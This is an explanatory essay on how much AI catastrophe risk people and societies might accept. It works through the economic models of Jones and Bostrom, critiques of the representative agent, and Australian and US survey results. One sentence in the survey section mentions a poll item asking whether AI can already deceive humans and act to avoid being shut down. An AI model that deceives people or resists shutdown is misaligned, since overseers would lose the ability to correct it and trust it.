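# How societies could decide how much AI catastrophe risk to accept when people differ

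## One risk shared by people who differ

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might make people far richer and healthier, but it might also kill everyone. A few economists and philosophers have studied how much risk of extinction a society should accept for those benefits. The answer differs greatly from person to person, because people stand to gain and lose different amounts.

"Advanced" here means machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans and so could replace human labour altogether, as in Growiec and Prettner (2026), *The Economics of p(doom)*. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something close to it.) Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions society should continue rapid progress towards such systems and when it should stop. The optimistic case in the earlier working paper, Jones (2023),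 *The A.I. Dilemma*, is growth of 10 percent a year, against roughly 2 percent a year in the United States over the past century and a half. Incomes would then rise more than 50-fold in 40 years, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024). American output per head doubled over the last 40 years. AI might also bring cures for cancer and heart disease.

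The danger is that people build something smarter than themselves, its goals conflict with theirs, and they lose the conflict. Jones suspects that if AI is powerful enough to transform living standards, it is probably also powerful enough to end human life. If so, nobody can simply choose the gains without the risk.

The alternative, holding back either for good or until the technology is safer, is not safe either. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), many of them from diseases and ageing that it might cure. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who will die fairly soon without it. The comparison is useful, but the patient decides only about their own body, while developing superintelligence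 would put everyone at risk at once, including healthy people.

### Why this is unlike smoking or climbing

Extinction from AI is a common risk, meaning one that strikes either everyone or no one. People often risk death for something they want, but a smoker can quit or cut down to five cigarettes a day, and a climber can choose an easier route or stay in the valley. With extinction from AI, no one can opt out or take less risk than others. Even a person who has never touched a computer would die with everyone else. Once a company or government builds and releases an AI system that carries this risk, that single decision fixes the risk for the entire population.

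A person's acceptance threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still prefer developing advanced AI to not developing it. Three people might have thresholds of 1 percent, 5 percent and 20 percent when the true risk is 4 percent. If the risk came from climbing a mountain, the first person could stay home while the other two climbed. But developing AI would expose all three to the risk, so no policy suits them all. Either the first person bears a risk four times their limit, or the other two go without a technology they consider worth the risk.

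Everyone shares the risk of an AI catastrophe, but benefits such as money and medical treatment can go to some people and not to others. A person can therefore bear a full share of the risk and receive very little in return.

Evidence suggests that people judge imposed risks much more harshly than chosen ones. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”* reports that in 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure across various activities and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. The figure is rough, and it assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with.

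Psychologists instead asked people directly. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a well-known 1978 survey of members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands. They recruited 83 Americans online to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from smoking and mountain climbing to nuclear power. Participants also rated each one on nine scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care can avert it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once. The ranking of risks had hardly changed in almost 40 years. But dread, the gut-level fear of some hazards, had more influence on perceived risk than in 1978 and was more closely tied to a risk being involuntary and uncontrollable. Participants rated nuclear power riskier than smoking, with averages of 64 and 56.

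AI was not among the 30 items, and the sample was small. But extinction from AI would be involuntary, beyond personal control, catastrophic and certainly fatal, which would put it at or near the far end of several of those scales. Many people would therefore probably object to it more strongly than to an equal chance of dying while climbing a mountain. Whether a social decision should give weight to that objection or treat it as a bias is a separate question.

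*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between a risk of dying along with everyone else and an equal risk of dying alone, because both shorten their expected life by the same amount. The difference does matter to someone who cares about their descendants, because children can outlive a parent who dies alone.

### Three ideas for weighing a gamble

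The economics of this subject runs on three ideas, all of them fairly simple.

To value a gamble by its expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it is) by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a woman rates her life as it is at 60, her life after AI goes well at 80, and being dead at 0. With a 10 percent chance of death, developing AI is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 to her, which is more than 60. With a 30 percent chance, it is worth 56, so she would rather hold back. The two options tie at 25 percent, which is her acceptance threshold.

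A number like 80 depends largely on risk aversion, which in these models means how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. An extra thousand dollars matters far more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists summarise the speed of this decline in a single number, gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich the person already is. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the first doubling delivers half of all the benefit that any amount of money could ever bring. Someone with a gamma of 2 therefore has little reason to risk their life to become 50 times richer. In one of Jones's examples, moving gamma from 1 to 2 cuts the risk worth taking from about one in three to about 4 percent.

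The word "aversion" can mislead here because gamma describes how people value consumption, and nobody has shown that it also describes how they feel about extinction. Growiec and Prettner use it for both, as Jones does, but warn that the link is not obvious.

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the welfare of many people into one ranking of outcomes for society. In a society of two people, expected utilities might be 40 and 50 if the society holds back from developing AI, and 70 and 30 if it goes ahead. A utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, favours development by 100 to 90. A rule that considers only the worst-off person favours holding back, because 40 is better than 30. The rules reflect different views about how much one person's loss counts against another's gain, and neither is mistaken. Both require comparing one person's utility with another's,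 which is harder than this example makes it look.

### The representative agent

Most economic models of AI risk avoid that comparison by assuming that people do not differ. They use a representative agent, a single imagined person whose preferences stand in for the whole population's. In Jones's simplest model, N people have the same consumption and utility function, and a planner adds up their welfare. If AI development continues a little longer, each person gains some growth and faces the same small extra chance of death. The total gain and total loss are both N times one person's, so N cancels out and a society of eight billion should accept the same risk that one of its members would.

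Growiec and Prettner reach much the same position in a different way. They ask how much risk a benevolent social planner would tolerate, and give that planner one utility function, defined over humanity's consumption, with one value of gamma at a time. They discuss other welfare functions, including one that considers only the worst-off person, but leave inequality out of their calculations. They also say it is unclear how differences in people's attitudes would combine.

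Modeling a single agent lets a reader see how the tolerable risk changes when growth is faster or when AI also extends life, without many other differences obscuring the effect. Jones says the aim is to bring out the forces at work and not to produce an exact answer, and a single agent suits that purpose. But the result is misleading when someone reads it as what society would want.

Economists have long complained about this. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". Kirman's most striking objection is that the agent can prefer one situation to another while every person it stands for prefers the reverse, even when the agent's choices match the sum of theirs. This can happen, but it is perhaps not the main worry. According to *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, a paper on this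 problem, the known examples were fragile.

Jackson and Yariv (2018) prove a more relevant result in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*. They consider people who share a common reward, such as members of a household or users of a public good, but differ in risk aversion. Each person has a constant gamma, which is also the standard assumption in the AI models. They prove that no agent with a constant gamma can represent such a group, because the group's combined gamma changes with the size of the reward.

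In their formula, the combined gamma falls as people get richer. For two people with equal weight, one with a gamma of 1 and the other with a gamma of 3, and with today's consumption set at 1, the combined gamma is 2 today. It falls to 1.4 if both become twice as rich, and to about 1.02 if both become ten times as rich. By then extra consumption does almost nothing for the cautious person, so nearly all further change in total utility comes from the bolder one. In the very rich futures that AI might bring, the value of extra consumption would therefore be almost the same as for the bolder person alone. A modeller who used the average gamma of 2 throughout would miss this change.

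A society can still rank its options with a utilitarian sum, but the resulting ranking isn't that of any typical person, and someone has to defend the choice of weights.

### What the average conceals

If everyone were identical, they would all have the same threshold for how much risk to accept. Real people differ in at least four ways that change their thresholds.

Age is the most obvious difference. Bostrom's simplest model compares the 40 years the average person has left with the years they could expect if superintelligence were developed. If success would add only 20 years, developing it raises the average person's life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below one in three. By the same arithmetic, the threshold is 80 percent for someone with five years left and about 22 percent for someone with 70 years left.

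People also differ in wealth. Jones notes that people on low incomes, whether in poor countries or in the United States, would be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards, while the rich would gain less from more money and would be risking a comfortable life. Attitudes to risk also vary among people of the same age and income.

The fourth difference is in expected gains, and it can undo the effect of the second. A poor person may value an extra thousand dollars very highly but have no reason to expect it. Someone who owns shares in an AI company and someone whose job the company's product eliminates face the same chance of extinction for different rewards. Growiec and Prettner think large parts of the population could end up worse off even if AI serves human well-being in general. Anyone who expects to be in that group has an acceptance threshold of zero, because they would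 be taking a risk in exchange for a loss.

People also disagree about how big the danger is. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton) to above 95 percent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). Two people who want the same things from life and would both accept a risk of up to 5 percent could still vote in opposite ways if one believes LeCun and the other believes Hinton. Better evidence could in principle settle their disagreement, but not one between an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old who both put the danger at 10 percent and disagree about whether to accept it.

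An analysis that considers real people instead of an average person has to answer four questions. How much risk would each person accept? How should a society combine their answers when it can act on only one? Who makes the decision, which may fall to a few political leaders and chief executives who are unusually tolerant of risk? If the decision-makers go ahead, what do they owe the people who would have refused?

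## How much risk one person would accept

Suppose AI development is a single gamble. If it goes wrong, a person dies at once, and if it goes right, they get whatever life AI makes possible. If society holds back, they live the life they would have had anyway. Let V0 be the value of that ordinary life, V1 the value of life after AI succeeds, and zero the value of death. With a chance x of catastrophe, going ahead is worth (1 − x) × V1, because the bad outcome adds nothing. The two options tie when this equals V0, so the person's acceptance threshold is

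x = 1 − V0/V1

The woman in the earlier example, who rated her present life at 60 and a successful AI future at 80, would accept a risk of up to 1 − 60/80, or 25 percent. Jones uses the same formula with society's welfare in place of one person's.

The risk a person should accept depends only on the ratio of how good their life would be with AI to how good it would be without it. If AI would make their life twice as good, they should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. To accept a 90 percent risk, they would have to expect a life ten times as good.

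Setting death at zero is fine for a person who cares only about their own life, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. But anyone who minds extinction more than their own death, for their children's sake, should set extinction below zero, which lowers their threshold. If the woman set extinction at −20, her threshold would fall from 25 to 20 percent.

V1 is the hardest part to estimate because nobody knows what life after advanced AI would be like. Bostrom measures it mainly in years of life and Jones mainly in money, which is partly why Bostrom gets a threshold of 97 percent and Jones gets less than 5 percent for a cautious person.

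### Age and years left

Bostrom's go/no-go model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left (V0), which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, Bostrom supposes that medicine defeats ageing, so everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, a person would live another 1,400 years on average (V1). Launching therefore raises the average person's life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below the threshold of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

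Life might get better as well as longer, so Bostrom multiplies the years by a weight for their quality. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent, and if it is ten times as good, to 99.7 percent. These increases are small because the extra years alone put the threshold close to 100 percent. Quality matters much more when AI adds only 20 years. The threshold then rises from 33 percent to 67 percent if life is twice as good, and to 93 percent if it is ten times as good.

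These figures are for someone with an average number of years left. Now take three people aged 20, 40 and 75, with 60, 40 and 10 years left, and suppose that success would add 20 years to each life. (These are round numbers for illustration, not forecasts.)

| Age | Years left without AI | Years left if AI succeeds | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
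| 75 | 10 | 30 | 67% |

The same 20 years would triple the oldest person's remaining life but lengthen the youngest person's by only a third. If the true risk were 30 percent, the 20-year-old would refuse and the other two would accept. Illness has the same effect as age, so a 30-year-old with ten years to live would have the 75-year-old's threshold.

With Bostrom's 1,400 years, the disagreement almost disappears. The thresholds become 96, 97 and 99 percent, because 60 years and 10 years are both tiny next to 1,400. On this arithmetic, young and old differ seriously over whether to take the risk only if AI's medical gains are fairly modest. (They can still differ over when to take it.)

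That conclusion depends on valuing a year in the distant future as highly as this one, which many people don't. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts for about half as much as this year. Bostrom finds that at this rate, if waiting would not make AI any safer, it is best to launch when the risk is 20 percent and never to launch when it is 50 percent. The threshold under his formula is about 44 percent, less than half the undiscounted figure.

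Discounting also makes the thresholds differ widely by age again. At 3 percent a year, with 1,400 years still on offer, they are about 34 percent for the 20-year-old, 44 percent for the 40-year-old and 76 percent for the 75-year-old. These figures probably understate the gap, because the formula assumes that each person's yearly chance of death stays constant until AI arrives, whereas most 20-year-olds can count on several more decades. If the 20-year-old were certain to live all 60 years, their threshold would be only about 15 percent.

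The go/no-go model also treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year life. By that reasoning, a person should be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them. Bostrom accepts that few people would take that bet, and tries a version in which each additional year is worth somewhat less than the one before. He takes the size of the decline from health economics. In the go/no-go model, this lowers the 97 percent threshold to about 93 percent, and the 40-year-old's threshold for 20 extra years from 33 to 26 percent.

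That correction looks too mild. A person with those preferences would still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and probably not many people would. The estimates also come from research on ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is a guess. Bostrom says the models do not on their own support any particular policy.

### Wealth and expected gains

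Jones first asks how much risk higher income is worth, without counting any gains in life expectancy. In the simplest version, society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off. For each year that the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a chance δ (delta) that everyone dies. Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year.

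To compare economic growth with the risk of death, Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. A typical American estimate of the value of a 40-year-old's life is about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years they have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. This multiple is the value-of-life ratio, v.

Now consider running the AI for one more year. The person gains g, as a share of consumption, in every year they have left. They also take a chance δ of losing all those years, each worth v times a year's consumption, so the cost per year is v × δ. Since gain and cost both apply to every remaining year, the number of years cancels out. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

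g > vδ

In Jones's main example, growth is 10 percent and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 percent. For an average American, the gain is worth 10 percent of a year's consumption and the risk is as bad as losing 6 percent, so the AI should run.

It should not run for ever, because v rises as people get richer. They have more to lose, and an extra dollar does less for them. With log utility, which means a gamma of 1, v rises in step with the logarithm of consumption, so after T years it has reached v + gT. The person stops when the cost has caught up with the gain, which happens when v + gT = g/δ. Solving for T gives

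T = 1/δ − v/g

In Jones's example that is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Growth of 10 percent for 40 years multiplies income by about 55. The chance of extinction over the same period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

That one in three is the total risk this person would have run by the time they chose to stop, when the last year of growth was only just worth its danger. They would accept a higher risk if they had to take or refuse the whole package, with 55 times their income if all went well. With log utility, v is also the utility of a year of life, and it would rise from 6 to 10, so they would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent.

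Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up", and the answer is extremely sensitive to them. At 2 percent a year, the first year of AI would cost 12 percent of a year's consumption and add only 10 percent, so the same person would never switch it on. At 1.5 percent, they would run it for just under seven years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. A small error in the estimated yearly risk can therefore lead someone with the same preferences to reject AI entirely instead of accepting a large total risk.

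Jones gives no figures for richer and poorer people, but they are easy to calculate from the formula. With log utility, v is about 3.7 for someone with a tenth of average US consumption and about 8.3 for someone with ten times the average. The table keeps growth at 10 percent and the yearly risk at 1 percent.

| Yearly consumption | v | Slowest growth worth the risk | Years of AI | Total risk accepted |
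|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 3.7 | 3.7% | 63 | 47% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 6 | 6% | 40 | 33% |
| $400,000 | 8.3 | 8.3% | 17 | 16% |

All three people would stop at the same standard of living, about 55 times today's US average. Reaching it would raise the poor person's consumption about 550-fold and the rich person's five- to sixfold.

The table assumes that growth reaches everyone equally, which is a large assumption. If the poor person's income grew by only 3 percent a year, perhaps because foreign companies owned the AI, they would refuse to run it at all. For them, each year of risk is as bad as losing 3.7 percent of a year's consumption. The other two, whose incomes would grow by 10 percent a year, would still want to go ahead.

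How much risk a person would accept depends on how much growth AI adds to what would have happened anyway. In Jones's simple model, income stays flat unless the AI is running. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, reworked the model with 2 percent growth in the years without AI. In a case very close to log utility, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, that cuts the total risk accepted from about 31 percent to about 14 percent.

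The gains may also come later than the dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not speed up much until machines can do the great majority of the tasks that still hold production back. Harm could come sooner, because an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. If so, there may be a period when g is still small but δ is not. During that period, g > vδ would not hold for many people who would welcome the finished technology.

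The effect of age would also reverse if income rose gradually. Suppose AI adds no years to the same three people's lives, but after a one-off risk of death their income grows by 10 percent a year instead of staying flat. With log utility and a starting v of 6, the average value of a year over the rest of their lives rises to 9 for the 20-year-old, 8 for the 40-year-old and 6.5 for the 75-year-old. Their thresholds are 33, 25 and 8 percent. The 75-year-old, who accepted the most risk when AI offered extra years, now accepts the least, because they would die before most of the money arrived.

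### Attitude to risk

Log utility implies a high tolerance for risk. With it, Jones's average American would run the AI for 40 years. With a gamma of 2, they would run it for four and a half years, become 57 percent richer and accept a total risk of about 4 percent. With a gamma of 3, they would stop after less than two and a half years, with 27 percent more income and a risk of about 2 percent.

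When gamma is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can raise utility. When Jones fits the model to a v of 6 with a gamma of 2, a year of an average American's life has a utility of 6 today, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Even unlimited wealth would make that life only a sixth better, so a person should accept a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent, to get it. With a gamma of 3, the maximum utility is 6.5 and the most risk a person should accept is about 8 percent.

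A higher gamma also makes wealth matter more. With a gamma of 2 and the same growth and yearly risk as before, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a total risk of about 11 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept none.

But with a high gamma, the model fails for the very poor. At a gamma of 2, the value of a year of life falls to zero when consumption is about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the US average. This implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead, yet billions of people live on less and plainly want to keep living. With log utility, the value reaches zero only at about $100 a year. Jones fitted the model to the average American, and with a high gamma it can't be used to estimate how much risk the world's poorest people would accept.

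Jones also has a more realistic version, in which income grows by 2 percent a year without AI and people face a 1 percent chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. AI brings a one-off risk of extinction. Jones presents this as a choice for society, but the thresholds are the same for one person who discounts the future by 1 percent a year.

| Gamma | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited income at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
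|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a gamma of exactly 1, a person should accept any risk short of certain death for unlimited income. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a gamma above 1. For the two cautious people in the table, unlimited income is hardly better than fast growth, since both soon bring them close to the ceiling.

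Longer life has a much larger effect. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in this model doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the threshold rises from 4.9 to 29 percent at a gamma of 2. In SIEPR's interview, Jones says it goes from 4 percent to "25 percent or even more". The published version of the paper, which Jones (2025) summarises in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, has slightly lower figures but still a large increase, from 2 percent or less at gammas of 2 and 3 to 25 percent with halved mortality, even at a gamma of 3.

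This happens because the benefit of extra years is not capped the way the benefit of extra money is. In Jones's model, the yearly discount and the yearly chance of death together shrink the value of the future by 2 percent a year. Halving the death rate reduces that to 1.5 percent. This alone gives a risk threshold of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, even for someone who has no use for more money.

Patience can therefore lower or raise the risk a cautious person would accept, depending on whether AI also extends life. If someone with a gamma of 2 does not discount the future at all, their threshold for unlimited income alone drops from 7.1 percent to just under 5, since ordinary growth would have made them rich eventually. If AI also halves the death rate, their threshold rises from about 30 percent to 52, because they put full weight on the later years they would gain.

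Much of the gap between Jones's cautious 4.9 percent and Bostrom's 97 percent comes from different assumptions about how far medicine would extend life. If Jones's person with a gamma of 2 could expect to live Bostrom's 1,400 years, they would accept a risk of up to about 50 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from Jones's discount rate of 1 percent a year, which reduces the value of future centuries that Bostrom's simplest model counts in full.

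## What people say they would accept

The formulas produced thresholds from about 2 percent, for a cautious person who would gain only money, to 97 percent or more, for someone who could expect to live another 1,400 years. Public surveys suggest much lower limits, but very few include a question about the maximum acceptable probability, so researchers mostly have to infer people's limits from other answers.

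### Twenty more years for a 1 percent risk

The closest match to the models comes from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, in which University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of them would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The median respondent would therefore accept a risk of at most about 1 percent for those benefits. Noetel does not report how much risk the other half would take.

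In the models, the 20-year-old would accept a risk of up to 25 percent in exchange for 20 extra years of life, and the 40-year-old up to 33 percent. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lowers the younger person's threshold to about 9 percent, which is still far above 1 percent, and solving climate change should raise it. Impatience is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the models' thresholds and 1 percent. A 40-year-old who was certain to live another 40 years would refuse a 1 percent risk for 20 more only if they discounted the future by at least about 11 percent a year.

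A more likely explanation is that people mind extinction much more than their own death. In the same formula, someone with 40 years left to live would refuse if they thought extinction was at least 50 times as bad as dying alone. Many people could easily feel that way, so a refusal may be well considered. But some respondents may not have believed the offer, or may have objected to anyone taking such a gamble.

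Noetel reports that 80 percent of SARA respondents would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and that even 50-year delays had majority support. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a 10-year delay, or nearly 8 percent of everyone alive. If AI could have saved most of them, the delay would cause more deaths among people alive today than it prevented. Respondents may not have considered this, since Noetel's description of the trade-off includes no benefit that the delay would postpone. Still, most adults would not live to see the end of a 50-year delay, so its supporters can hardly have been thinking only of what AI might do for them.

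### As safe as flying

SARA's best-known result is that 94 percent of respondents expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, and the worldwide toll at about 150 deaths a year. He puts the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher based on expert forecasters' estimates, which is equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day, and 30,000 times higher based on AI experts' estimates.

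The comparison appears to rest on expected deaths per year. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, or about five full Dreamliners a day. Over the 75 years to 2100, that adds up to 45 million deaths, roughly 0.6 percent of eight billion people. A 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed a little over a quarter of humanity would give the same number of expected deaths. The forecasters' range runs from 2 to 12 percent.

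The ratio depends on the unit. A 2 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 is about 14,000 times aviation's yearly toll, 600,000 times the risk of a single flight, and 2,000 times the risk of taking 300 flights over a lifetime. The figure of 4,000 is therefore not very meaningful, but the gap is large on all of these measures. Even a 0.01 percent chance of extinction, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, would be about 70 times aviation's yearly toll.

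The 94 percent is harder to turn into an acceptance threshold. Read literally, the aviation standard allows about a 1.4 in a million chance of extinction by 2100. Jones's most cautious person would accept more than 10,000 times that risk for faster growth. And if the half of the sample who did not refuse a 1 percent risk would accept it, then at least 44 percent of respondents gave both answers, even though a 1 percent risk is about 7,000 times the aviation limit.

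That need not be a contradiction, because a person might want airline standards for everyday AI products and still accept a bigger risk for 20 more years of life. Noetel does not quote the question, so it is unclear whether respondents pictured a chatbot, a self-driving car or something that could end civilisation. Most people also have little feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a thousand, and few know how safe flying is, so many respondents probably took "as safe as flying" to mean "very safe".

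### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person finds acceptable, and gave his own as 2 percent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, explains that Aaronson would accept this much risk because humanity faces many other threats even without advanced AI, and he hopes AI will save us from them.

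Häggström does not say exactly how much risk he would accept, only that it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver, unlike the companies, asks his passengers first. Häggström also notes that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He does not think this settles the matter, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

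In an exchange on Häggström's blog, a commenter said they would accept a 1 percent risk and seriously consider 20 percent. Häggström replied that this clashed with his experience of ordinary people, but admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. SARA suggests that other people share each of their views, at least on a 1 percent risk.

Häggström's more important warning concerns what the 2 percent applies to. If a company treats it as the limit for one new model, it will presumably apply the same limit to the next, and so will its competitors. When each release carries a risk p, the chance of catastrophe over n releases is

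1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 18 percent after 10 releases and passes 50 percent at the 35th. To keep the total over 35 releases to 2 percent, a society would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.06 percent. It would also need to count every company's releases together, because five companies that each kept their own total to 2 percent would together impose a risk of nearly 10 percent.

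The formula assumes that each release adds a separate 2 percent risk, however many earlier releases were safe. If the risk instead came from one shared uncertainty, such as whether a common training method works, each safe release would be some evidence that the next was safe too, and the total risk would grow more slowly. But later models are more capable, so the safety of weaker ones may be only slight evidence about them. A risk limit has little meaning unless it is clear whether it covers one model, one year or the whole development of AI.

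Aaronson has also given 2 percent as an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which is easy to confuse with the limit on the risk he would accept. He says in *On being wrong about AI* that he reached the estimate, half in jest, by taking the geometric mean of the 50 percent that his "rationalist" friends might consider sane and the 0.1 percent that his other friends might. It covers only the classic scenario in which an AI pursues some pointless goal at humanity's expense. He thinks an existential catastrophe that AI helps cause in some way is much more likely.

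### Conditions for building superintelligence

Other polls are about when, if ever, anyone should build superintelligence. The polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults this in the autumn of 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "superhuman AI" would far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The description did not include a probability of disaster.

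In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who would wait for confirmation that it is safe. For "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans, the figures were 17 and 40 percent.

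Someone who says "never" may be unwilling to accept any risk of catastrophe, or may object to superintelligence for unrelated reasons, such as the power it would give its owners. Someone who says "not until it is safe" would accept some risk, because no technology is perfectly safe, but we can't tell how much from that answer. One person might consider a 1 percent risk safe enough, while another might insist on one in a million.

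Only 5 percent of respondents wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because about another 11 percent would leave development to normal business processes, and about a fifth gave an intermediate answer or were unsure. The poll does show a clear majority against building superintelligence under present conditions, but it doesn't settle whether that majority could refuse or consent for everyone else.

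Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 72 percent said superhuman AI should never be developed or should be developed only once proven safe, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. The caution may have come before the knowledge, because the test included whether AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to know that. By contrast, people who described themselves as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

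Bostrom's very high thresholds depend on an end to ageing, which many people seem to find less attractive than ordinary medical progress. Eighty-three percent of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but only 58 percent said the same of "ending disease, aging, and death" with superhuman AI. The comparison is rough because the two questions concern different technologies.

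### What people expect to gain

People's expectations of AI also vary widely. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Charles Jones co-wrote, compared the expectations of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It found that 91 percent of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

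A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports a survey of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026. When the researchers entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied US growth rate for 2030 was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for staff. Differing beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest part of that gap.

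Jones's rule, g > vδ, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the economy would have grown by 2 percent anyway, AI adds 3.4 points to growth in the public's case and 15.1 in the staff's. If v is 6 for both, another year of AI is worth a risk of up to about 0.6 percent to the typical member of the public and 2.5 percent to the typical employee. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the typical member of the public would stop and the typical employee would carry on, even though they value life and money in the same way.

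But people who expect more from AI don't always expect to gain from it. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports a similar mixture from an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, in which curing disease was the leading hope and job loss the leading fear.

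### How much the wording matters

Small changes in a question can change these results a lot. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64 percent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, while Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) put the figure at 46 percent. Lowy offered two answers and almost everyone picked one, so the difference may come largely from how easily people in each survey could decline to take sides. Lowy's figure rose from 52 percent in 2024, which is better evidence of a real change because the question stayed the same.

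American polls from 2023 show a similar effect. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 30 percent of respondents thought the pace of AI development was fine, 2.5 percent thought it too slow and 19 percent were uncertain, which leaves just under half who thought it too fast. A different poll asked whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and 72 percent chose slowing down. With a more detailed version of that question, 72 percent again chose slowing down, but support for speeding up rose from 8 to 15 percent.

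People also agree with conflicting statements. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 52 percent of AI and machine-learning workers supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation had the most support of any approach in the same group, so some of them must have backed both. A question in which people have to choose between a stated benefit and a stated risk, as in SARA's, avoids this problem, but they then have to imagine something very unfamiliar.

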